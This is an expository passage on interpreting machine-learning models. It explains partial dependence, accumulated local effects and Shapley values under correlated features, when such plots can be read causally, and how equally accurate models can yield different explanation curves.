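A model that is accurate on test data can still extrapolate absurdly. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the Boston housing data (506 records). The best, a linear regression with pairwise interactions, explained about 92% of the variance in house values on the test set. It predicted a value of $6,000 for house 63, whose real value was $8,800. Yet the Shapley value of the tax rate for this house was $448,000, because the calculation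 included predictions as low as −$1 million for invented combinations of features.

Extrapolation had much less effect on their random forest. A forest that averages training outcomes can't return a value outside the range of those outcomes, which limits the error but also makes it harder to notice. For example, the Titanic forest's prediction for an eight-year-old engineer will always be a plausible-looking probability.

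Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, separates two objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that some combinations of feature values are impossible, such as a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall. The second, which Grömping considers more important, is that a flexible model may predict badly for combinations that are possible but missing from its training data. For example, a first-class passenger with a very cheap ticket could have existed, so it is reasonable to ask for a prediction, but the forest may have learned nothing useful for making one.

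### Averaging only over cases that have the value

The averages in PD and breakdown plots are marginal, because they include every case at every value. Conditional averaging, which Friedman rejected in favour of PD, uses only the cases that really have the value z, or nearly have it:

marginal average at z = E[ f(z, R) ]

conditional average at z = E[ f(z, R) | the feature really equals z ]

R again stands for all the other features. A conditional curve for a single feature needs only one run of the model over the real data, which means 2,207 predictions for the Titanic list.

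The conditional curve for x₁ runs from 0 to 1 in all four models above, because it uses only real cases and the models give the same predictions for those. Conditional averaging attributes an effect to x₁ even in the model x₂, which never uses x₁, because knowing x₁ is enough to know x₂. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning*, compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where a feature takes on the effect of a correlated feature that the analyst left out.

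A conditional breakdown of the case (1, 1) has the same property. In each of the four models, whichever feature comes first contributes +0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so both have a Shapley value of 0.25. These values measure how much knowing each feature tells us about the prediction, and they don't show which feature the model uses.

Conditional averages also become hard to estimate after the first few steps of a breakdown. The Titanic list contains only 12 boys in second class, and few or none of them would also match on fare, port and family. The software must then estimate how the features depend on one another, and any error in that estimate affects the bars. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to produce realistic values for a related calculation, which measures a feature's importance. They convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale, predict the feature of interest from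 the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and convert back. They prove that the new values follow the original distribution if the dependence between the features has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula. Yes-or-no features such as gender don't fit this scheme well.

The literature on breakdown plots can mislead readers about which average the plots use. Gosiewska and Biecek write conditional averages in their formulas, but their algorithm uses marginal averages. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ and the case (1, 1), the formula taken literally gives x₁ a contribution of +0.5 if x₁ comes first, while the algorithm gives it zero.

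*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lundberg and Lee proposed conditional expectations for SHAP in 2017 but replaced them with marginal ones, which were easier to compute. Later researchers developed ways to estimate the conditional version. Two packages can therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same prediction, so it is worth checking which expectation each one uses.

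### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems, and later revised the paper with Jingyu Zhu. The idea is to change a feature only slightly, and only for cases that are already close to the new value. For a numerical feature, the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
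2. Run the model twice for every case, with the feature at the lower end of the case's interval and then at the upper end. Leave the other features alone.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

If interval k runs from b_(k−1) to b_k, the curve at z is

ALE(z) = sum over intervals k up to z of { mean over the cases in k of [f(b_k, rest) − f(b_(k−1), rest)] } − constant

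A lender's model shows why taking differences helps. It predicts the probability of repayment as 0.10, plus 0.01 for every £1,000 of income and 0.02 for every £1,000 of savings. Applicants with higher incomes also have more savings. Income is split into two intervals, £20,000 to £30,000 and £30,000 to £40,000.

| Income | Savings | Real prediction | At the interval's lower end | At the upper end |
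|---|---|---|---|---|
| £22,000 | £2,000 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| £28,000 | £4,000 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| £32,000 | £10,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| £38,000 | £12,000 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The average prediction for real applicants is 0.41 in the lower interval and 0.67 in the upper one. A conditional curve would rise by 0.26 for an extra £10,000 of income, but 0.16 of this comes from savings. The ALE curve rises by 0.10 in each interval, which is the effect of income alone in the model. Each difference is between two predictions for the same applicant with only income changed, so savings cancel out. If a model never uses a feature, every difference is zero and the ALE curve is flat.

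Apley tested ALE on 200 simulated cases that lay close to the line x₁ = x₂, with an outcome of x₁ + x₂². A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well, but its PD curves were far from the true effects. For example, the PD average at x₁ = 0.2 includes the combination x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, whose true outcome is 1.01. If the tree groups this combination with training cases near (0.9, 0.9), it predicts about 1.71. The ALE curves were close to the true effects for both features.

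Apley repeated the simulation 50 times with neural networks and a slightly noisier outcome. The ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The problem did not show up in cross-validation, where the networks explained about 97% of the variance, close to the maximum possible with that much noise.

ALE is also fast to compute. A curve takes two predictions per case, regardless of the number of intervals, so the Titanic forest needs 4,414 for age. In Apley's example with census data on 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a PD curve about 9 minutes. A plot of two features together took 15 seconds with ALE and 35 minutes with PD. The PD and ALE curves were nearly identical in this example, so correlated features don't always spoil a PD plot.

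### Where ALE runs into difficulty

ALE needs cases in every interval. Narrow intervals contain few cases and give noisy averages, while wide ones require larger changes to the feature, which reintroduces extrapolation. Gaps in the data cause the same problem. The Titanic list has no fares between zero, recorded mostly for crew, and the price of the cheapest tickets. To cross this gap, the calculation has to set passengers' fares to zero.

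Two-valued features have only one gap, and it covers their whole range. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables*, gives a version of ALE for this situation:

ALE(1) − ALE(0) = E[ f(1, R) − f(0, R) | the feature really equals 0 ]

In the four-model example, only the case (0, 0) has x₁ = 0, so ALE computes the effect of x₁ as f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). That is 1 for the models x₁ and OR, and 0 for x₂ and AND. The calculation still relies on the impossible case (1, 0). Starting from the cases with x₁ = 1 would instead give f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), which reverses the results for AND and OR. ALE can't separate the effects of features that always vary together in the data. It also needs an order for categories such as port of embarkation, because it accumulates effects from left to right.

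An ALE curve also adds up the effects of small changes for different people. Its rise between ages 8 and 40 combines the effects of slightly changing the ages of children, teenagers and adults, so it doesn't show how the model's prediction would change if one person's age went from 8 to 40. The curve's height at any age is not an average prediction. Simulations by Heiß and colleagues showed that ALE estimates are also more sensitive to sample size than PD estimates.

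### Grömping's defence of partial dependence

The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* says that a PD plot "cannot be trusted" when features are correlated, and calls ALE an unbiased alternative. Grömping objects that the two curves have different targets, and that ALE's target can be the stranger one. The argument uses a model with a simple interaction:

f(x₁, x₂) = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

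The feature x₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. For any fixed x₁, the output is linear in x₂, so every CP profile for x₂ is a straight line. The PD curve is the average of these profiles, 210 + 0.5x₂, whatever the correlation between the features.

The ALE curve for x₂ is straight only if the features are uncorrelated. Its slope at three values of x₂ is as follows:

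| Correlation | x₂ = 40 | x₂ = 50 | x₂ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The direction in which the ALE curve bends therefore depends on the population, even when the function is the same. With a positive correlation, cases with high x₂ tend to have high x₁, which makes their profiles steeper. ALE correctly reflects the slopes of the cases at each point, but an analyst could easily conclude that the effect of x₂ is curved when it is a straight line for every case.

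Apley discusses a similar example, f = x₁ × x₂, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The PD curve for x₁ is flat, and the ALE curve is

ALE(x₁) = (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1)

(The 2016 paper omits the division by 2.) Apley finds it unclear which curve is more meaningful, and advises against interpreting either without considering the interaction. That seems right, since when two correlated features interact strongly, plotting them together matters more than choosing between PD and ALE.

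Grömping's examples with exact formulas show that correlation does not distort what PD aims to measure. But a forest's PD curve may still miss that target because, as Grömping acknowledges, the forest may extrapolate badly. Grömping proposes a stratified PD plot, which draws a separate PD curve for each group defined by the correlated feature. The correlation is weaker within a group, so the curves require less extrapolation.

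### A feature that helps without being linked to the outcome

Correlation can also mislead readers even when the model extrapolates perfectly. Suppose a clinic's thermometer reads too high in a warm room. The room's temperature is unrelated to who is ill, but a classifier can use it to correct the reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Wilming and colleagues analyse a model of this kind. A person's class z is −1 or +1. The first feature is z plus noise, and the second is only noise, with a correlation of c between the two noises. If s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, the best possible classifier predicts class +1 when this score is positive:

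f(x) = α [x₁ − c(s₁/s₂)x₂], where α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²)

In one of their settings, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the score is about 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂. Although x₂ is independent of the class and its conditional curve is flat, its PD curve has a slope of −0.71, slightly steeper in absolute terms than the PD curve for x₁.

Shapley values complicate this apparent argument for conditional averaging. With conditional averages, x₂ contributes nothing to a breakdown if it comes first, but usually contributes something if it comes last, because it corrects x₁. Its conditional Shapley value is therefore generally not zero and also depends on x₁.

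Wilming and colleagues conclude that PD plots and many other methods assign importance to a feature that has none. The conclusion follows from their definition, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. That definition is too narrow for explaining a model. A classifier that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two independent coin tosses lands heads needs both tosses, even though neither alone is associated with the answer. The thermometer model uses the room's temperature, so its PD curve should slope, but it would be a mistake to tell a doctor that people in warm rooms are less likely to be ill. Wilming and colleagues also note that their analysis covers only a linear model, and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the outcome.

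### Explaining the function or respecting the data

Molnar and colleagues describe marginal methods as true to the model but not to the data, and conditional methods as the reverse. Which to use depends on the question. Suppose a bank's model uses occupation but not gender, and women more often work in occupations with low scores. An auditor checking whether the model uses the gender column should average marginally, which gives a flat curve. That curve would hide the lower scores women receive, so an auditor looking for that gap should average conditionally. The conditional curve shows the gap, but it would mislead someone checking whether the model uses gender.

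There are reasons besides simplicity to explain the function as it is. A deployed model will return an output for any record it receives, including one with a typing error or from an unfamiliar population, so its behaviour far from the data can matter. Marginal averaging also never attributes an effect to a feature the model does not use. Those who prefer to follow the data's distribution reply that nobody trained or tested the model on impossible cases, so its outputs there are largely accidental. A PD curve nevertheless gives those outputs the same weight as well-supported predictions.

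Marginal averaging is the better starting point for a claim about how one particular model uses a feature, provided the analyst checks how much of the curve depends on extrapolation. ALE is a good second method for comparison. If the two curves agree, correlation is probably causing little distortion. If they differ, the cause may be bad extrapolation or an interaction between correlated features, and the individual CP profiles can help the analyst tell which. Conditional curves are useful for describing how predictions differ between groups, but calling that difference "the effect" of a feature can easily mislead.

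### Checks for correlated features

The first check is to measure how strongly the features depend on one another. The ordinary correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relationships. If x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and x₂ is its square, their correlation is zero even though x₁ determines x₂ completely. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend adding at least one measure that detects other patterns, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Pairwise measures can still miss a feature that depends on several others together, so the analyst can also train a model to predict each feature from the rest. The better the model predicts a feature, the less that feature can realistically change while the others stay fixed.

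The next step is to mark on the plot where the data are. Hooker and Mentch draw each CP profile as a solid line over the values that are plausible given the case's other features, and as a broken line elsewhere. They could calculate the plausible range because they simulated their data from a known distribution. With real data, the analyst has to estimate the range, for example from the ages of people with the same gender and class. For two-feature plots, Apley blacks out the cells that contain no training cases.

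The analyst can then shorten the plotted range to leave out values with little support. Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts of the CP profiles can be strongly misleading. In the four-model example, this would leave only (0, 0) at x₁ = 0 and only (1, 1) at x₁ = 1, so the curve for the model x₂ would run from 0 to 1, just as the conditional curve does. It is safer to choose a group of people for whom the whole range is plausible and average over all of them at every point. For instance, leaving the crew out of the reference data removes the eight-year-old stokers from the PD curve for age. The curve then describes the model's predictions for passengers only.

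When features nearly always move together, as crew membership and a zero fare do, it makes more sense to change them together. Molnar and colleagues suggest grouping features that depend strongly on one another but only weakly on features outside the group. iBreakDown won't necessarily find these groups, because it merges features that interact, whether or not they are correlated. In the four-model example, changing x₁ and x₂ together changes every model's output from 0 to 1, and a shared breakdown bar for the case (1, 1) is +0.5 in all four. The shared bar doesn't divide the credit between x₁ and x₂, but it uses only cases that exist.

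## When a profile can be read as cause and effect

Even without extrapolation, a profile may describe only the classifier's output. Readers usually want to know what would happen in the world, for example whether a treatment would save the patient or whether a higher credit score would stop the borrower from defaulting.

### An effect on the output and an effect on the outcome

If only one feature's value changes and the model's output changes as a result, the new value is the cause. In this sense, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) is right that a partial dependence (PD) plot "provides a clear and causal interpretation". The paper bases this description on how predictions change when a feature changes.

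The claim holds only for the model's prediction. In the same passage, Islam and colleagues caution readers about correlated features, but not about reading the curve as an effect on real outcomes. Their example plots a model's predicted mortgage defaults against credit score. A credit score largely summarises how someone has handled debt in the past, so raising the recorded score would change the model's output but not the borrower's ability to pay.

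A feature can predict an outcome without causing it. A more recent survey, *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), is therefore wrong, as a general description, to say that PD and individual curves express the relationship between "the outcomes and the causes". Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* gives an obvious example, a model that predicts the temperature from ice-cream consumption. Its PD curve rises because people eat more ice cream on hot days, not because eating ice cream raises the temperature.

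### A missing confounder

The curve for the lung-cancer model in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* is more tempting to read as cause and effect, because treatment does affect survival. But the curve can show the effect in the wrong direction. In an invented example, half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and doctors give the aggressive treatment mostly to the severely ill.

| | Survival with standard treatment | Survival with aggressive treatment | Share given aggressive treatment |
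|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 0.80 | 0.90 | 20% |
| Severely ill | 0.30 | 0.40 | 80% |

Aggressive treatment raises survival by 0.10 in both groups, from 0.30 to 0.40 for severely ill patients and from 0.80 to 0.90 for less ill patients. But 80% of the patients who receive it are severely ill, so their overall survival rate is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.50. Only 20% of the patients who receive standard treatment are severely ill, so their rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. If the records leave out severity, the best possible model predicts these two rates, and its PD curve falls by 0.20 from standard to aggressive treatment. If the records include severity, the PD values are (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65 for aggressive treatment and (0.80 + 0.30)/2 = 0.55 for standard treatment, so the curve rises by 0.10, the true effect.

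Severity is a confounder because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. An unmeasured confounder can also make a useless treatment look effective. In an example from *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026), a hidden variable C affects both the outcome and the second of two treatments. In a model with only the two treatments, the second one predicts the outcome. Once C is included, the expected outcome is the first treatment plus C, and the second treatment no longer contributes.

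### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes a similar problem in a medical project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One system learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

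The researchers assumed that their neural networks, the most accurate models, had learned the same thing. They chose logistic regression instead, because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable kind of model on 14,199 of these patients, using 46 features, and again found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect that patients with those conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care.

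Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers this model suitable for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to know how many asthmatics die under the usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how many would die without it. The data contain few asthmatics who went without that care.

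Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Either change would remove the dangerous recommendation, but the height of a redrawn graph would come from expert judgement. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of asthma would not be enough to choose the patient's care, which is the hospital's decision, since the hospital can't change whether the patient has asthma.

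### The back-door formula

Sometimes a PD curve does show an effect in the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes E[Y | do(X = z)] for the average outcome if someone set X to z for everybody. This generally differs from the average outcome among people who already have the value z. In 1993 Pearl showed that under certain conditions it is possible to calculate the first quantity from ordinary observations, using the "back-door adjustment" formula:

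E[Y | do(X = z)] = average over R of E[Y | X = z, R]

Here R stands for a suitable set of other variables, drawn from their distribution in the whole population. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this is Friedman's formula for partial dependence, with the expected outcome in place of the model's output. For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected outcome is a probability, which is what a classifier estimates. In the lung-cancer example, the model that includes severity has PD values of 0.65 for the aggressive treatment and 0.55 for the standard one, which are also the survival rates doctors would see if they gave every patient that treatment.

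The formula is valid only if R meets Pearl's two "back-door" conditions:

1. R contains no consequence of X.
2. R blocks every back-door path between X and the outcome, meaning every chain of influences that connects them through an arrow pointing into X.

A back-door path usually runs through a common cause of the feature and the outcome, such as severity, and including that cause as a feature in the model blocks the path. In the ice-cream example, the outcome causes the feature, so no choice of other features would let us read the profile as cause and effect.

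Reading the curve causally also requires the model to be accurate. In a 2024 talk, Zhao adds two standard assumptions. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of person has some chance of having each value of X. Without it, the model has to extrapolate. The second is consistency, which means that "setting X to z" has one definite meaning. Body mass index may not meet this assumption, because a patient can lose weight through exercise or through illness, and these affect survival very differently.

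Adding every available feature to the model can violate the second condition. Suppose an analyst studies whether a vitamin supplement prevents heart disease. Health-conscious people take the supplement and also visit the doctor often. People with a family history of heart disease also visit often, and they are more likely to become ill. Among frequent visitors, those who take the supplement are less likely to have a family history, because their health-consciousness already accounts for the visits. A model that includes the number of visits but neither of its causes will therefore make a useless supplement look protective. Zhao and Hastie include such a path in their diagrams and call the middle variable, here the number of visits, a "collider" because two arrows meet there.

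A PD plot averages over all the other features in the model, so the analyst has to choose those features before training. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, because a consequence of X or a collider can improve the predictions.

Dassen tested the conditions with random forests on simulated data from five causal structures, drawing 20 PD curves for each structure at each of three noise levels and three sample sizes, from 100 to 10,000 cases. To find the true effect, Dassen set X to each value, recalculated everything that depends on it, and averaged the outcome. When the other feature, Z, was a cause of X, a cause of both X and the outcome, or unrelated to either, the PD curves were close to the true effect, apart from some distortion at the ends.

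Partial dependence (PD) curves failed in both structures where Z was a consequence of X. When X affected the outcome only through Z, the true curve rose, but the PD curves sloped downwards in four of the nine settings. When X also acted directly, the PD curves were much too flat. More data did not help, and the mismatch was worst with 10,000 cases and the most noise.

### What Zhao and Hastie found in real data

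Zhao and Hastie first apply the idea to house values in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution does not cause any other feature, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block all back-door paths. They train a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a Bayesian model made of trees. The PD curves suggest that pollution hardly matters until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where house values drop. The forest's individual curves all drop at about the same point.

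This conflicts with the assumption in an earlier economic analysis that the value of clean air changes smoothly. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or is a proxy for something unmeasured. All three models are built from decision trees, whose predictions always change in steps, so their agreement is weak evidence for a real threshold.

In the raw data, Boston house values tend to rise with distance from the employment centres, but the forest's individual curves fall, mostly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that living near the centre is attractive in itself but brings disadvantages such as crime. If so, the scatter plot shows the total effect of distance, including its effect through crime, while the model's curves show the effect that remains when crime and the other features stay fixed.

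A car's origin shows a similar contrast. Among 398 car models from 1970 to 1982, Japanese cars have the best fuel economy and American cars the worst, but American engines are on average more than twice as large. With engine size and the other features fixed, the forest predicts only slightly better fuel economy for Japanese cars than for European ones, and slightly worse for American cars. Acceleration is strongly correlated with fuel economy, but its PD curves show only a small effect, whose direction differs among the three algorithms.

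The last example covers 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable. Editors usually choose the keywords and title late in the publishing process, so Zhao and Hastie treat all the other features as possible confounders. Articles with more keywords get more shares, but the PD curve suggests that the number of keywords has a much smaller effect, and only below four keywords. Strongly positive or negative titles go with up to 30% more shares in the raw data, but at most 10% more in the PD curve.

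Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that the causal assumptions in all these examples rest on their subjective judgement. They recommend using the plots to suggest hypotheses, then testing those with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. None of their examples includes such a test, so we don't know how close the curves are to the real effects.

### A consequence that reverses the sign

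A PD curve can have the wrong sign for a practical decision even when the model is perfect and nothing is missing from the data. Suppose a student's log-odds of passing an exam are

log-odds = P + 2F

where P is the weekly hours of solitary practice and F the weekly hours of feedback from a teacher, both measured as differences from the average. Students have limited time, so each extra hour of practice leaves one hour less for feedback.

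| | P | F | Log-odds | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One more hour of practice, same feedback | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| One more hour of practice, one hour less feedback | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Same practice, one hour less feedback | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The PD curve for P rises by 1 log-odds unit per hour because the software leaves everyone's feedback unchanged. In reality, an extra hour of practice also reduces feedback, and the log-odds fall by 1. The direct effect is +1, the indirect effect through lost feedback is −2, and the total effect is −1. On the probability scale, the direct and indirect changes are +0.23 and −0.38, which don't add up to the total change of −0.23.

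Feedback is a mediator here, a variable through which practice affects the result. The PD curve is useful to a school that can guarantee the same amount of feedback, but a student deciding how to spend the week needs to know the total effect of practice. If nothing else influences both practice and the exam result, a model trained on P alone would show the correct downward slope, although it would predict individual results less accurately.

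### One data set, two causal stories

The data may not show whether a feature is a confounder or a mediator. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, gives a small example in which the outcome occurs only when both an exposure A and another variable W are present.

| A | W | Share of people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
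| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 1 |

A perfect classifier returns A × W. Its PD curve rises from 0 when A is 0 to 0.5 when A is 1, because half the people have W. Two different causal processes could have produced the table.

In one history, W comes first, and people who have it are more likely to be exposed. Exposing everyone would produce the outcome in the half who have W, so the total effect is 0.5, the same as the PD difference. In the other, the exposure comes first and raises the chance of W from 1/4 to 3/4. Exposing everyone would then give three quarters of them both W and the outcome, so the total effect is 0.75. The PD difference of 0.5 is only a direct effect in this case, with W kept at its present frequency.

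Both histories produce the same table, so neither more data of this kind nor a better model could distinguish them. Ghassami's example is the effect of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, on uric acid in the blood. Weak kidneys remove less PFAS, which would make kidney function a confounder, but PFAS may also damage the kidneys, which would make kidney function a mediator. Ghassami doesn't discuss PD plots, but recommends estimating the same average difference because it has a causal meaning in both histories. Readers still need to know which history is true before they can call that difference the total effect.

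### Causal dependence plots

If the analyst knows how the features affect one another, the plot can take this into account. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, presented a method for this in 2024. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, with an equation for each feature that depends on others, and the software then takes these steps:

1. Set the chosen feature to a grid value for one case.
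2. Use the causal model to calculate how that case's other features would change as a result.
3. Run the classifier on the changed record.
4. Repeat for every case and grid value, then plot the individual curves and their average.

The total dependence curve includes both the change in the chosen feature and the changes it causes in other features. In the exam model, this curve falls by 1 in log-odds for each hour of practice. The indirect curve includes only the changes in the other features and keeps the chosen feature at its observed value, so it falls by 2 per hour. For the direct curve, the software changes the chosen feature and then resets all the features it affects to their observed values.

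Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct curve is the same as the PD curve. After the reset, a record differs from the original only in the chosen feature, so it is the same record that PD software builds, and the classifier returns the same output. This holds for every record and grid value, so the individual curves match, and so do their averages, whatever the causal model. Loftus and colleagues call this the first universally valid causal interpretation of PD plots. They say its most important limitation is that it applies to the model's output and not necessarily to the real outcome.

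They call this curve "natural direct dependence", which is easy to confuse with the standard "natural direct effect". The standard effect keeps the mediator at the value it would have without the exposure, while the PD curve keeps it at its observed value. In the second history of Ghassami's example, a quarter of people would have W if nobody were exposed, so the natural direct effect is 0.25 and the PD difference is 0.5. Zhao shows that for a two-valued feature, accumulated local effects (ALE) use the same formula as the standard effect, and in this example they give 0.25.

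In their main simulation, Loftus and colleagues use parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Raising P from 0 to 1 directly lowers salary by 1 but raises funding by 2, for a total effect of +1 on salary. In a random forest trained on such data, the total curve rises clearly and the PD curve rises only weakly. The true direct effect is negative, so the PD curve has the wrong sign even as an estimate of the direct effect. The forest probably uses P partly as a proxy for funding, because the two are strongly correlated. ALE and Shapley plots looked much like the PD plot.

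Another test of the method used measurements of proteins in human cells, for which biologists have published a causal diagram. A neural network predicts the level of one protein, p44/42, from the levels of the others. As the level of the protein PKA increases, the prediction falls overall in the PD, ALE and Shapley plots but rises in the total curve. Changing PKA in a cell would also change the proteins it acts on. The total curve includes those changes, so it is the relevant one for an experimenter, provided that the diagram and the network are right.

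The method's main weakness is that it depends on a correct causal model. In another simulation, Loftus and colleagues gave the software a causal model with one arrow reversed, and the plots were misleading even though the predictive model was good. When the causal model was correct but the predictive model was poor, the plots described the predictions accurately but not the process that generated the data.

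When the causal model is unknown, an algorithm can try to infer it from data. For a breast-cancer dataset, one such algorithm could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse. Loftus and colleagues drew the curves for both directions and for no link, and the apparent effect of cell shape on the predicted class depended on which of the three they assumed, especially in the total curve. They recommend showing the range of curves across plausible causal models, and note that this range is not a confidence interval.

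The causal model can also include a variable that the classifier doesn't use. For the bank model that uses occupation but not gender, an auditor could draw a total curve for gender that shows how it affects the predictions through occupation. The auditor would have to supply and defend the assumptions about how gender affects occupation, but the bank would only need to let the auditor run its model.

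### One person's curve and one person's bars

A patient's ceteris paribus (CP) profile for a treatment may not show the treatment's effect on that patient, although its other name, individual conditional expectation, suggests that it does. Zhao and Hastie call the name potentially misleading because, even with a perfect model, the curve gives the expected outcome at each value only if none of the fixed features is a consequence of the one that varies. For example, if a drug works by lowering blood pressure and the model includes blood pressure after treatment, the patient's profile for the drug can be flat.

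Suppose that all the causal conditions hold, and a patient's profile rises from a 0.50 chance of survival without the drug to 0.70 with it. These chances are still averages over people with the same recorded features. Among 100 such patients, the drug may save 20 and harm nobody, or it may save 50 and kill 30 who would otherwise have lived. Both possibilities give the same two survival rates, so even a randomised trial that only compares those rates can't distinguish between them. The profile therefore doesn't show whether the drug would save this patient, kill them or make no difference.

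Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend individual curves for precision medicine, in which doctors fit the treatment to the patient. Choosing a treatment from these curves requires the same causal assumptions as before, as well as accurate estimates for much smaller groups of similar patients.

A breakdown bar shows even less about what caused an outcome. The breakdown of Johnny D's prediction doesn't use whether he survived, and the bars would still add up to the prediction if it were badly wrong. For an asthmatic with pneumonia, a breakdown of the hospital model would probably include a bar for asthma that lowers the predicted risk of death. A doctor who read that bar as a cause would conclude that asthma protected the patient, when in fact intensive care did.

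## Equally accurate models and deliberately misleading plots

A causal reading of a profile assumes, among other things, that the model is accurate. But several models can be about equally accurate yet have different profiles, so even a correct plot of one model may be weak evidence about the data. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event very differently.

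### Same accuracy, different curves

*Performance is not enough* (Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues, 2023) shows that two equally accurate models can have different partial dependence (PD) profiles even with a single feature. In its example, the feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is |x|^0.366 when x is positive and −|x|^0.366 when it is negative, so it rises steeply near zero and flattens towards the ends. The best straight line is 1.27x, and the best model with one step predicts −0.73 below zero and +0.73 above it. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0415 and explain about 93% of the variance. With only one feature, the PD profile is the model itself, so one plot shows a steady rise and the other a jump. More data would not make one model more accurate than the other, but a plot of their errors would show that both are wrong.

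Their main example has three features, each pair with a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise. The third feature plays no part in the outcome. Four models trained on 1,000 such cases all explain 72.9% of the variance in a separate test set, but their PD profiles differ:

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Rises | Rises less than a third as steeply | Falls slightly |
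| Decision tree | Rises, then levels off | Flat | Flat |
| Random forest | Rises | Rises about half as much | Rises about half as much |
| Neural network | Rises | Rises about as much | Changes direction |

Biecek and colleagues chose the settings and random seeds to make the accuracies match, so the example shows that equally accurate models can have different curves, but not how often they do. They also refitted each model to resampled data to draw 95% bands around the curves, and the bands hardly overlap. Refitting one kind of model therefore doesn't show how much another kind's curve would differ.

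Classifiers trained on real data can differ in the same way. In *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) predicted six-month survival for 101 adults with a rare and often fatal inflammatory syndrome. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.81 on the test data, and nine other models exceeded 0.77. With so few patients, a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

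All three models that Kobylińska and colleagues examined closely predict low survival for patients with very few platelets, the cells that stop bleeding. As the platelet count rises, the forest's curve soon flattens, while the curves of the two gradient boosting models keep changing. The boosting models also predict a 70–80% chance of survival when blood clots in the normal time, and less than 60% when clotting takes longer than about 40 seconds. The researchers consider this more medically plausible than the forest's curve, although the forest has the higher AUC.

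Such differences can be found automatically by calculating the share of a feature's range over which two profiles move in different directions. This share was above 50% for both platelets and clotting time. On four other medical data sets, the average over all features for the most different pair of good models was between 19% and 42%. The measure can exaggerate differences because it counts a flat stretch as a different direction from a rise. A stepped profile and a straight one with the same overall trend therefore get a high score.

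### Averaging the profiles of all the good models

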